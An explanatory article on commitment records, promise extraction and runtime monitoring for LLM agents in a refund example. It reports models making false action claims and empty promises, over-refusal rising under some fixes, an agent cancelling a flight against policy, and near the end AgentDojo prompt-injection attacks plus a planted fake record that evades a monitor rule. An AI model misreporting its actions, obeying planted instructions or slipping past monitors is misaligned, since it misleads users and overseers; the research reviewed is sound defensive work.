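Debtor x commits to creditor y that if l holds, x will keep condition m true until d holds. Examples include keeping a lawn green and paying down a mortgage. For the backup, l is "the company has opened an account", m is "a current backup exists" and d is "the company has closed the account". If m fails after l has come true, the commitment enters the *sustain* state, and the debtor has to restore m. Restoring m returns the commitment to its detached state, and d coming true discharges the commitment.

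The test for violation is the weak point for an auditor. In the published life cycle, a maintenance commitment is violated when m is false and the debtor doesn't expect to restore it. The verdict therefore depends on the debtor's beliefs, which public commitments were supposed to make irrelevant. A time limit on repairs would solve this, because a third party can use timestamps to check a commitment such as "The agent replaces a failed backup within four hours."

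### Commitments about other commitments

Since a condition can be about almost anything, it can also be about another commitment. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of course slides, gives this *nested commitment*:

C(Seller, Buyer, pay, C(Shipper, Buyer, true, deliverGoods))

If the buyer pays, the seller must get the shipper to commit to delivering the goods. The seller discharges this commitment when the shipper takes on the duty, even if the goods never arrive. The seller can't fulfil it alone, because one agent can't commit another. *Empty Commitments* uses the same principle to explain why "a colleague will call you back" fails when an agent has no way to pass on the request.

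Compensation is a more common use. Chopra and Singh write a commitment whose detach clause is the violation of another commitment. In their example, a merchant will refund 110% of the payment if it breaks its promise to ship. The shop in the parcel example could add C(shop, customer, the refund commitment is violated, the customer has received a 10-euro voucher within 5 days of the violation). That entry would stay conditional until the end of day 7 and become detached when the refund fell short.

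Nesting can leave a debtor unaware that anything is due. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) describes a sale in which an escrow service holds the customer's payment. The service is committed to passing the money to the merchant once the merchant has discharged its commitment to the customer by having the goods shipped. The service doesn't learn of the shipment from the original messages, so the merchant may expect money that the service has no reason to send. Tosca generates the extra messages needed to notify the service.

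### Promises and claims

Every commitment so far has been *practical*, meaning that the debtor has to bring something about. Singh's 2008 paper also discusses *dialectical* commitments, in which the debtor takes a position on what is true. A stock quote may be a claim about the current price (dialectical), a promise to sell at that price (practical), or both.

Customer support often produces both practical and dialectical commitments. "We will refund you 120 euros" is practical. "Your refund left our account this morning" is dialectical. If it is false, the shop is answerable for a false statement and still owes the 120 euros. If a ledger recorded the first commitment as discharged because of the second, the debtor's own report would count as payment.

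In the formal model, Singh interprets a claim by the moments at which it is true, and a promise by the stretches of time that end with the promised condition coming true. This affects how commitments combine. If a merchant promises to ship goods and to send a warranty, there may be no moment at which both conditions hold. Conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "the merchant has shipped the goods", avoid this problem, and Telang and colleagues assume in their 2019 article that the basic conditions are of this kind.

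### The context

Singh's 1999 paper used a different four-part form, C(x, y, G, p), with a debtor x, a creditor y, a condition p and a *context* G, which is the group within which the commitment stands. Later versions made the antecedent a separate part and usually left the context out of the formula, but somebody still has to supply the context.

The context provides what Singh calls the "court of appeals" for disputes between debtor and creditor. Its rules determine when a debtor may cancel a commitment, and it can itself release a debtor. It also usually imposes the penalties, which Telang and colleagues keep out of the commitment. In their example, an online marketplace might close the account of a buyer who wins an auction and doesn't pay.

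The shop's own returns policy would be a poor context for the refund commitment because the shop is the debtor, and if it were also the context, it could release itself. Singh's definition avoids this by requiring the context to be a group that contains both parties, such as a marketplace with its members or a country with its consumer law.

Contexts also impose general commitments about particular commitments. Singh calls these *metacommitments* and argues that a society's norms consist of them. The system prompt instruction "honour refund promises" resembles a metacommitment if the agent's role obliges it to follow the prompt. The agent owes this standing commitment to the shop, so a customer can show that the shop broke a particular promise without seeing the general one.

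### What newer records add

Recent designs for language-model agents add to the four basic parts. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest single entry, with nine fields. The table lists the five added fields, using the refund as an example.

| Field | What it is for | Possible refund entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Locates this obligation among similar ones | The promise number, repeated on the payment |
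| Due date | Gives the deadline separately from the result | Three days after the scan |
| Source of authority | Points to the grounds on which the party was entitled to commit | The returns policy in force that week, with its refund cap |
| Evidence rule | Says which records can prove performance | The bank's record of the transfer |
| Remedy | Says what follows a breach | The missing sum and a 10-euro voucher |

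Early systems used an arbitrary label as the identifier for each commitment. Chopra, Christie and Singh object that such labels have no connection with the underlying events. For example, the label "commitment 4417" doesn't help anyone match a bank transfer to the commitment. The identifier is therefore most useful when it is a number that already appears on the order, the scan and the payment.

The source of authority fills a gap in the four-part form, which does not show whether the agent was entitled to promise 120 euros. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes two organisations whose agents negotiate a block of hotel rooms. The record separates the agreed terms, each organisation's authority to accept them, and the rooms the hotel has set aside. Wang and colleagues' nine fields do not cover that last item. This hardly matters for a refund, but an agent that sells rooms can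 make an authorised promise that the hotel cannot keep because it has no rooms available.

An evidence rule sets out in advance what the parties will accept as proof. Without one, the shop might rely on the payments agent's message and the customer on a bank statement. The remedy field overlaps with a nested compensation commitment, but the nested commitment has its own state, so an auditor can see whether the shop paid the compensation, which remedy text inside the first entry wouldn't show.

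*Empty Commitments* adds a time window and a condition for release to the basic four. The store in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) contains the promise, the person the agent owes it to, any delegates that person has named, and a status. It has no due date because its purpose is to establish who has *standing*, the power to release that particular commitment.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate commitment record. When one agent hands work to another, the record holds an identifier, a version number, the two parties, the requested outcome and a set of terms. The terms include an activation condition, which roughly corresponds to the antecedent, and a completion criterion, which is roughly a test for the consequent. They also cover permissions, budget and timing. The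 record begins as a request and binds the receiving agent only once that agent accepts. Any change to the terms needs a new version and a new agreement.

Nguyen and colleagues use nine states, and several familiar names have new meanings. In the table, the creditor is the agent that delegated the work.

| State | Classic meaning | In Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discharged | The consequent is true | The creditor has verified that the outcome meets the criterion |
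| Cancelled | The debtor withdrew before anything was due | The creditor ended the commitment before verified completion |
| Expired | The antecedent can no longer come true | The deadline or validity period ended with the matter unresolved |

The change to "expired" could mislead an auditor. If nobody had verified the shortfall by the end of day 7, this scheme could classify the refund as expired, which in the classic vocabulary would mean the shop had never owed the customer anything. Anyone who combines records from two systems therefore has to compare how they define the states before counting violations.

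The change to "discharged" gives the creditor more power, because a creditor that never checks the work can keep a finished job open. Nguyen and colleagues specify, though, that insufficient evidence alone doesn't prove a violation. A shop issuing refunds would have to wait for customers to confirm that they had been paid, and many never would. It would do better to use the bank's record as proof of payment. If the shop uses the same bank and returns policy for every refund, it can state the evidence rule and the source of authority once, and fill in only the parties, the conditions, the due date and the promise number each time.

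## Turning promises and instructions into commitments

The promise number may already be on the order, but the parties, condition, result and deadline have to come from what somebody said. Agents mostly use ordinary prose, even with each other. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The agents could send each other money and goods but had no shared record of their agreements.

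Suppose the shop's support agent had written "We'll sort your refund soon" instead of promising 120 euros within 3 days of the scan. To turn that vaguer message into an entry, a program has to detect that it commits somebody, identify the debtor and creditor, and extract the condition, result and deadline. It then has to get the parties to confirm the entry, and store it.

### From a sentence to an entry

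**Detecting the promise.** A sentence like this can be a promise or just a polite way to end a conversation. *Empty Commitments* uses lists of examples to separate the two. "I'll follow up" and "we'll be in touch" count as promises, so the refund sentence presumably would too. "I can help you set reminders" doesn't count because it only describes an ability, nor does "feel free to ask anytime", which is a courtesy. Promises in a letter the agent drafts for the user don't count either, because they aren't the agent's own.

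Even people disagree about whether some sentences are promises. In *Smart To-Do* (Mukherjee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020), three judges decided which sentences in work emails were promises. Their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program trained on their labels found 84% of the promises (recall), and 86% of the sentences it flagged were promises (precision).

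Precision can be far lower where promises are rare. *Empty Commitments* ran its detector on chatbot logs from 2023 and 2024. Human reviewers checked 49 of the impossible promises it flagged and confirmed only seven. Most of the others were lines in stories, emails or role-play that the user had requested, or statements of what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply. A shop's support chats contain little fiction, so the detector would probably do better there.

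**Naming the parties.** "We" could mean the shop, the support agent or a refunds team. This ambiguity is common in customer service. In *Empty Commitments*, when models without tools played a utility company's support agent, 27.3% of their promises were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% when the same models played a general assistant. The creditor is usually easier to identify, although a customer may be writing on behalf of someone else.

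The refund sentence leaves some terms unclear. It has no condition, though the shop presumably wants the parcel back first, and "sort" might mean pay, decide or look into. The missing details may be elsewhere in the conversation. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 100 emails containing promises, 44 of which were replies. For 31 of those replies, the earlier email had a sentence that helped explain the promise. Similarly, the customer's first message might give the refund amount as 120 euros.

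Every commitment needs a deadline, but a promise or instruction may not include one. If the program fills in the 14 days from the returns policy, it records a date that the agent never mentioned.

Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose that agents in software teams routinely translate such remarks. In their example, a human team lead tells a coding agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours." (A pull request is a proposed change to the code.) The remark becomes:

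C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h)

The remark doesn't include the condition that the agent has submitted the pull request. Adding it is sensible if the agent is still working, but it can move the deadline. If the 24 hours run from submission and the agent submits two days after the remark, the lead has until the third day, even if they meant "by tomorrow". Dam and colleagues have built the core of their individual agents but have not yet implemented the commitments or studied how developers work with them.

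An ambiguity is easiest to settle before the agent sends the message. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes NL2Spec, a tool in which the model asks the user what an ambiguous requirement means. A support agent could similarly look up the policy and write, "We will refund 120 euros within 3 days of receiving your parcel. Is that what you expected?" The shop is bound whether or not the customer confirms, but confirmation is evidence that both sides understood the same terms.

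In the conceptual paper *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) suggest keeping commitments in a store outside the model. At each step, software would select the relevant commitments and add their current state to the model's input. This could supply the up-to-date list of refunds that a reminder needs. They also warn that models based on commitments need a lot of surrounding specification and may be cumbersome as a minimal starting point.

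Standing instructions are easier to translate in one respect, because a company can do it before any customer appears. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) start from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the company's policy documents. One model drafts rules in Cedar, a language for deciding whether to permit a request. A program rejects drafts with syntax errors or contradictions, and another model compares the rules with the original wording. Mondl and colleagues applied this method to an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. But Cedar doesn't store information between requests, so on its own it can't represent a refund that becomes due with a scan and stays due for three days.

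### Promises the agent has no means to keep

A program can extract a promise correctly and still be left with one that the agent can't carry out. *Empty Commitments* calls a promise *empty* if no sequence of actions available to the agent would produce the promised result when the condition holds and within the promised time. This depends only on how the company has set up the agent, so a checker can test for it as soon as the agent writes the promise. There are three kinds of failure:

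- A *capability* failure means that no tool performs the action, as when an agent without email says, "I'll email you the summary."
- A *temporal* failure means that the agent won't be running at the right time. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the agent runs only when the user writes.
- An *agentive* failure means that somebody else has to act and the agent has no way to assign the work.

When a suitable tool does exist, the agent must *anchor* the promise by calling the tool in the same turn, for example by creating the reminder it has just promised. The test checks only that the agent called the right tool and ignores the details, so a reminder for the wrong day or a payment request for the wrong amount would pass. The study also counts *false action claims*, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set no reminder.

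The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as sending a reminder, calling back, or remembering an allergy in the next conversation. They tested four small open-weight models (ones anyone can download), with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in five setups. The failure rate below is the share of the models' replies as a general assistant that contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false action claim.

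| Setup | What the agent can use | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus reminders and scheduled tasks | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes kept between conversations | 28.8% |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the one frontier model tested, had a much lower rate of 4.4%, mostly because it openly declined. When it had a scheduler, however, it made a suitable call in only 34.8% of replies and often asked a question first.

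The 45.9% figure probably overstates how often a shop's customers would receive an empty promise. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates. When the models had no tools, 51.7% of replies to these requests failed, compared with 12.0% of replies to the 26 requests taken from a customer-support collection. Both rates combine the general-assistant and support roles.

Models don't always use the right tool when they have it. Even with a scheduler, the small models left unanchored 7.6% of the promises that needed a call. This figure excludes replies that mainly asked for missing details.

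The study compares three ways to reduce failures. The first adds a few facts to the system prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second adds a "capability card" that also instructs the model to call the right tool or say no. The third runs a checker on each reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The danger is *over-refusal*, declining a request the agent could have carried out. The table gives changes in percentage points for the small models.

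| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting replies performs best, though over-refusal rose by 5.0 points in the memory setup. The same checker selects which replies to rewrite and scores the results, which may make this fix look better than it is. Rewriting also never adds a tool call, so a customer who asked for a reminder may get a more honest reply but still no reminder.

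The checker's accuracy matters as much to a ledger as the failure rates, because the checker's first stage does the extraction that a ledger needs. Two people labelled 300 replies from the small models without seeing the checker's output. The checker flagged 92% of the replies they judged to be failures (recall), but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their judgement (precision). Its typical mistake was to classify a refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Even if every such disagreement is counted in the models' favour, the failure rate without tools is at least 31.5%.

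Finding the promise itself was harder. The extractor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67 for picking out the exact words. It also missed about three in ten replies in which people found a promise. A shop that filled its ledger this way would have no entry for many of its promises, and an auditor could not tell from the ledger that they were missing.

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every model, including itself. The human labels cover only the small models, so nobody checked its verdicts on its own replies. It also ran under different sampling settings. The gap between 45.9% and 4.4% is large enough that some of it is very likely real, but the 4.4% is less certain than the 45.9%.

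If the support agent can neither make payments nor open a ticket, "We'll sort your refund soon" is an empty promise, and it is best not to send it. If the agent has already sent it, the ledger should still record it, because the customer may be relying on the promise and someone at the shop may be able to keep it.

### Agents that write the record themselves

Agents could avoid extraction by exchanging commitments instead of prose. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them should build it. A should hand over planks if B is the builder, and the finished table otherwise.

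A sends a proposal listing the steps it will take and the steps it wants B to take. B can accept, reject or make a counter-offer. A program then checks that the two sides agree on who does what, what changes hands and in which order. If they do, it creates two commitments. When B is the builder, these are roughly:

C(A, B, true, B has received the planks)

C(B, A, B has received the planks, the table is in the order chest)

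The program checks B's inventory to confirm that the planks have arrived. It records the delivery as an event, so the evidence remains after B uses up the planks.

Zhu and colleagues compared this method with prompted coordination, in which the same DeepSeek model talked the task through in natural language. Both methods almost always worked.

| Measure | Commitments | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 768 of 768 | 766 of 768 |
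| Output per task | 100 tokens | 276 tokens |
| Average time to agree | 4.3 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

The benefit was therefore lower token use rather than a higher success rate. Much of the reduction seems to come from the compact notation. When a small local model wrote the same fields in JSON, a wordier data format, it produced about as many tokens as in free-form conversation. The dialogue agents also submitted structured proposals and acceptances, so the test didn't compare recorded agreements with purely informal ones.

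Agents that share a small set of skills, such as a support agent and a payments agent in the same shop, could plausibly work like this. A customer won't write in a special notation, so the customer's messages will still need translation.

### When the record is precise and wrong

A precise record can misstate what the parties meant, and agents that fulfill it may then fail the people involved. In one test, *GenCoord* deliberately gave the agents wrong feedback about who should do the building. The agents fulfilled all 403 commitments they formed, but none of the 480 trials accomplished the original task. The same problem occurred without deliberate errors in the feedback when models chose assignments from written descriptions. Of 2,198 failures after agents had formed a commitment, 2,181 came from fulfilling the wrong one.

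Researchers who translate requirements into formal logic know this problem well. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their test set includes 182 faulty specifications in the language Dafny, all of which pass Dafny's own verification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications in the proof language Lean, found 21 that misinterpreted the problem, and warns that even human reviewers can miss subtle errors.

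*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) separates two kinds of error. A formula is *unsound* if it allows something the user didn't intend, and *incomplete* if it rules out something the user did intend. Suppose an agent promises a customer a refund of 120 euros. "The customer has received a refund" is unsound, because a refund of one euro would satisfy it. "The customer has received a single transfer of 120 euros" is incomplete if the parties would have accepted instalments. No program can rule out either error, because only the user knows what they meant.

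An incomplete rule can even look like a success. The rules that Mondl and colleagues generated blocked all 89 recorded runs in which an agent with unrestricted tools tried to change a medical record. The researchers measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not how useful the agent remained, so the result doesn't show whether the rules would allow a legitimate change.

People are poor at checking formal statements, which limits the value of asking the parties to confirm the record. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of logical rules guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. With three answers to choose from, they were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worst on rules that allowed a loss, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English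 didn't significantly help, though the translation kept the formula's structure, with nested conditions on separate lines. A refund is much simpler than these rules, but a customer who clicks "I agree" under a ledger entry has still confirmed very little.

A better approach may be to read the entry back in plain language. In the method of Amster and colleagues, one model describes the formal text without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the description with that requirement. The first model isn't shown the requirement because a model that has read "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the specification whether or not it is there. Averaged over correct and faulty translations, this method judged 88% to 93% correctly, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw both texts judged 80% to 84% correctly, and giving it the same hints as the second model closed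 about half of the gap. For a refund, the description might read, "The shop owes you nothing until it scans your parcel," and a customer who had understood "soon" differently would probably object.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a legal rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Between 45% and 67% of Texas traffic and wildlife rules passed before any repair. Passing is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because if the first translation drops a condition, the later ones will lack it too and the rule can still pass. Exceptions, and thresholds that depend on some other quantity, repeatedly caused problems. Refund promises often contain both, with an exception such as "unless the item is damaged" and a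 deadline that depends on the date of the scan.

Worked examples offer another check. *MENTOR* (2026) has one model translate a manual into formal rules while another invents sequences of actions and labels each as compliant or not. A program then looks for conflicts between the rules and the labels. A shop could show its staff similar cases, such as 100 euros paid on day 6 and nothing more by day 7, and ask whether the promise was kept. Most people would find judging such cases easier than reading a formula.

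All of these checks compare against the original words, so the ledger should keep those words, and the messages that explain them, beside the entry. An auditor can then notice a mistranslation long after the chat. But the shop can't overwrite the entry's terms without the customer's consent.

A shop that keeps both texts has to decide which one counts when they differ. If the customer never saw the entry, the words in the chat seem the fairer standard, since the shop chose both those words and the program that translated them. If the customer confirmed a plain-language version, that version is the better standard. Neither rule sets a date for "soon". The support agent may have chosen that word to avoid promising a date, and a program that inserts 14 days would create a duty that nobody accepted. It would be more accurate to store the sentence with its deadline marked as unresolved and have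 a staff member agree a date with the customer.

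## Telling from a log whether a commitment was broken

Once an entry has a definite result and date, a program called a monitor can check it mechanically. The monitor reads the event log and reports the state of each commitment. It needs rules that connect events such as a scan or a payment to states such as detached and violated, and can do this without a language model.

### How events change a commitment's state

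Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, provide a full set of such rules. The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot proposed, is a logic for working out what is true at a given time from a list of events. It calls a fact that can change a *fluent*. "The light is on" is a fluent, and pressing the switch starts it or stops it. The central rule is:

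holds_at(F, T) ← initiates(E, F, S) ∧ S < T ∧ ¬clipped(S, F, T)

In words, fluent F holds at time T if an event E started it at an earlier time S and no event stopped ("clipped") it between S and T.

Chesani and colleagues treat the state of a commitment as a fluent, a condition that can start and stop holding over time, such as "this refund commitment is detached". One set of rules applies to every commitment. If a result is due between times T1 and T2, an event that brings it about in that window changes the commitment from detached to discharged. If the commitment is still detached when any event arrives after T2, it becomes violated. For each business, a designer adds rules that specify which message creates which commitment and which events bring about the result.

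The "no event stopped it" part of the rule relies on a convention called negation as failure, which treats anything the log doesn't support as false. This lets a program detect a breach that consists of doing nothing. But the program also treats an unrecorded transfer as if it never happened, so the reliability of a "violated" result depends on how complete the log is.

### The refund log, day by day

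Suppose the shop's support agent made the refund promise on day 2 and numbered it 88. A monitor with these rules would process the log as follows.

| Day | Event | Effect of the rules | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The support agent promises 120 euros if the warehouse scans the parcel by day 5 | Creates the commitment | Conditional |
| 4 | The warehouse scans the parcel | The antecedent has come true in time, so the refund is due by the end of day 7 | Detached |
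| 5 | The support agent passes the job to the payments agent | None, because no rule here refers to a handover | Detached |
| 6 | The payments agent pays 100 euros | The total is below 120, so "refund 88 has been paid" doesn't start | Detached |
| 8 | The clock sends a signal | The deadline has passed and the commitment is still detached | Violated |

The payment on day 6 fails to discharge the commitment because the amount is part of the result. Chesani and colleagues treat the amount of a traffic fine the same way. If a driver who owed $100 paid $60, the payment would start the fluent "fine paid, $60". The commitment would stay open because it requires a different fluent, "fine paid, $100". Taken literally, exact matching would also reject a payment of $125, so a refund rule should set a minimum, as the Cupid version does.

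The commitment is violated as soon as day 7 ends, but these rules run only when an event arrives. If nothing happened until the customer complained on day 12, the ledger would list the refund as merely due until then. Chesani and colleagues suggest an "alarm" event that fires just after each deadline, which is the clock signal in the table. The ledger should also store the deadline, since a monitor may detect a breach after the day it occurs.

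If the shop sends the missing 20 euros on day 9, the commitment stays violated even though the customer now has all the money, because the discharge rule applies only to a commitment that is still open.

Early payment is harder to handle because, in these rules, only an event that happens after the debt arises can discharge it. A shop that paid 120 euros on day 3, before the scan, would therefore be in violation on day 8 although the customer had the money. Singh's discharge rule does count an early payment. Chesani and colleagues acknowledge both notions of satisfaction and say their rules could be extended to cover them. A designer has to choose one before the monitor runs, or two auditors could apply different notions to the same log and reach opposite verdicts.

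### Why some verdicts have to wait

A debtor who promises a payment without setting a deadline can't break that promise by delay alone. An auditor's log is always finite, so however long it runs without a payment, the payment could still come after the last entry. Chesani and colleagues therefore treat a commitment without a deadline as one that a debtor can discharge but never violate.

A prohibition works the other way round. If the shop promises not to phone before Monday, one call before then breaks the promise, but a monitor must wait until Monday begins to report that the shop kept it.

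Until the deciding moment, a commitment is neither kept nor broken, so a monitor needs a third verdict, "undecided". Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes software for attaching different monitors to the same agent and points out that two-valued verdicts can mislead. A monitor that looks only for violations will correctly return "no violation" for the refund on day 6, even though the shop may not have paid.

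A verdict can also be undecided because evidence is missing. A monitor usually receives only some fields of each event, since other software filters the log first. Ferrando shows that it can give exact answers if and only if the following condition holds for any two possible histories τ and τ′:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

Here obs is what the monitor receives and b is the correct verdict. Two histories that look the same to the monitor must have the same correct verdict. A payment log without amounts fails this condition, and Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields covers this case. Ferrando adds the converse, that if the condition holds, some method always gives the correct verdict.

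A ledger should label each undecided commitment as either "not yet due" or "evidence missing", because the first kind can be decided once the date passes, while the second stays undecided until somebody fetches the bank record.

Filtering can also change a verdict without anyone noticing. In Ferrando's example, a rule requires an approval within the last six observations. If the filter drops diagnostic messages as irrelevant, fewer observations separate the approval from the action, and an approval that was too old can fall within the six. Deadlines in clock time don't have this problem.

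### Matching events to the right commitment

A busy shop may have hundreds of refunds open at once. The rules of Chesani and colleagues contain variables, so one rule can cover them all. It can state that when debtor X promises creditor Y an amount A under number N, X becomes committed to paying Y that amount. When the promise to the customer arrives, the monitor sets X to the shop, Y to the customer, A to 120 and N to 88. A later payment counts towards this commitment only if its details match. Ferrando similarly warns that without a task identifier, approval for one task can become indistinguishable from approval for another.

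Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, give another reason to put the number in the conditions ("the customer has received 120 euros for return 88") instead of in a label on the commitment. Commitments combine, so if a bookseller has one commitment to send a book for $12 and another to send a second book for the same $12, the bookseller is committed to sending both. Numbers in the conditions carry over to the combined commitment, whereas a system using labels would have to work out which label to give it and keep track of where it came from.

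If a payment has no reference number, the log may not show which commitment it fulfils. Suppose the shop owes the same customer two refunds of 120 euros, one due by day 7 and the other by day 9, and a single transfer of 120 euros with a blank reference arrives on day 8. The first refund is already late. The shop has one breach if the transfer counts towards the second refund, but it will have two if the transfer counts towards the first and the shop doesn't pay again by day 9. The parties therefore need to agree on a rule in advance, such as applying unlabelled payments to the oldest debt.

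### When debtor and creditor have different logs

There is no longer a single log when a customer's agent is run by another company, because that agent sees only the messages it sends and receives. Chopra and Singh show how two parties can then disagree even though neither has made a mistake. A bookseller, Bookie, offers Alice a book for $12. Alice sends the money just as Bookie cancels the offer, so the two messages cross.

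| | First in the log | Second in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Her payment | Bookie's cancellation | Bookie owes her a book |
| Bookie | The cancellation | Alice's payment | The offer had ended, so nothing is due |

Chopra and Singh call a system *aligned* if the debtor's log implies every commitment that the creditor's log implies. The reverse isn't required, since they consider it harmless for a debtor to know of a commitment that the creditor hasn't heard about.

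Agents can stay aligned by following five principles:

- Repeating an offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before.
- Cancelling or releasing a commitment also removes any weaker version of it, but has no effect while a strictly stronger one holds.
- If a rejection arrives before the offer it refers to, the recipient treats the offer as already made and ended.
- A creditor who learns that the antecedent has come true tells the debtor, and a debtor who learns that the consequent has come true tells the creditor.
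- The parties settle beforehand whether a payment overrides a cancellation that crosses it, or the reverse.

If payment has priority, Bookie must commit unconditionally to sending the book when it receives Alice's $12. If cancellation has priority, Alice must release Bookie when she receives the cancellation.

Chopra and Singh prove that any system of agents that follows these principles is aligned whenever no message is in transit and every agent has sent the notices it owes. The proof goes step by step from one such moment to the next, and relies on each side learning of the other's changes. A creditor can gain a commitment only from the debtor's message or from news that the antecedent has come true, which the creditor must pass on to the debtor. A debtor can lose one only through the creditor's release, a cancellation that the debtor sends to the creditor, or a discharge that the debtor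 must report.

The agents need no shared ledger, and neither has to wait for the other's permission, which is useful when they belong to different companies. The proof assumes that no message gets lost and that messages from one sender to one recipient arrive in order, which ordinary email doesn't guarantee. It also assumes that both sides interpret the messages in the same way, which is harder to ensure when language models exchange prose. Because the method depends on the notices, it is probably safer for the surrounding software to send them than to rely on the model to do so.

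The theorem also doesn't cover cheating. If payment has priority, Alice can read the cancellation, pay anyway and insist on the book. Detecting this requires trustworthy evidence of when each message arrived. The one-way definition is also a weakness for an audit. In the parcel example, the shop sees the scan and the customer doesn't. The parties count as aligned, but a customer who doesn't know that the scan happened on day 4 can't tell that the refund is overdue on day 8. An auditable ledger should report the scan to the customer as well.

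### Replaying recorded attacks

The worked example had a clean log with every field the rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested formal monitoring on logs that other researchers had published. One collection, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in an email or web page can divert an agent. Another, STAC, contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in harm.

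Five rules each required approval before a risky action. The rules covered deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. An existing monitor, MonPoly, then checked the logs without running any agent.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
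| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The logic itself worked, since three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, reported the same 347 STAC chains. The weakness was in the logs, because no AgentDojo run contains an approval. Every transfer therefore counted as unapproved, whether an attacker or the user had asked for it. In the banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate runs. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

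Results improved when a rule could use more of the history. A narrower rule flagged only transfers to a payee who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. In the banking tasks, for the money rule alone, this cut false alarms from 44% of legitimate runs to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker who planted one line that looked like an account record could clear 94% of the transfers the narrower rule would have flagged. A revised rule accepted a payee only from the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made. This stopped all the planted lines tested, with no loss of detection.

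The benchmarks don't record enough to test rules like those for the refund. Neither has timestamps, so nobody can check whether a deadline was met. Only 6 of the 483 STAC chains contain an explicit approval, and in AgentDojo the user sends only one message, so has no chance to approve anything. The gap looks fixable, because in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, users gave permission before a change to the data in 52.5% of 1,980 conversations.

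Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, a session number, the state before, the state after, and how much to trust the source. This would be a large improvement, but a refund monitor would also need the amount and the promise number.

The 70% detection rate is weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch a missed refund, because all five rules concern unauthorized actions rather than failures to act. With a correct ledger entry and a complete log, a monitor can find an overdue refund by simple arithmetic. Most errors would come from promises missing from the ledger and payments missing from the log.

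### Model judges and simple checks

Many companies would rather have a second language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent did its job. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared this with other methods on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's native scoring compares the final database with a reference answer. The simplest method, a trace check, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

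The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same conversation. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring failed. In one of these, an agent cancelled a flight reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

Two people labelled 120 conversations to find out which method was right. In 53 of them the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and 55 were entirely correct.

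| Method | Wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 40 | 9 |
| Trace check | 24 | 2 |
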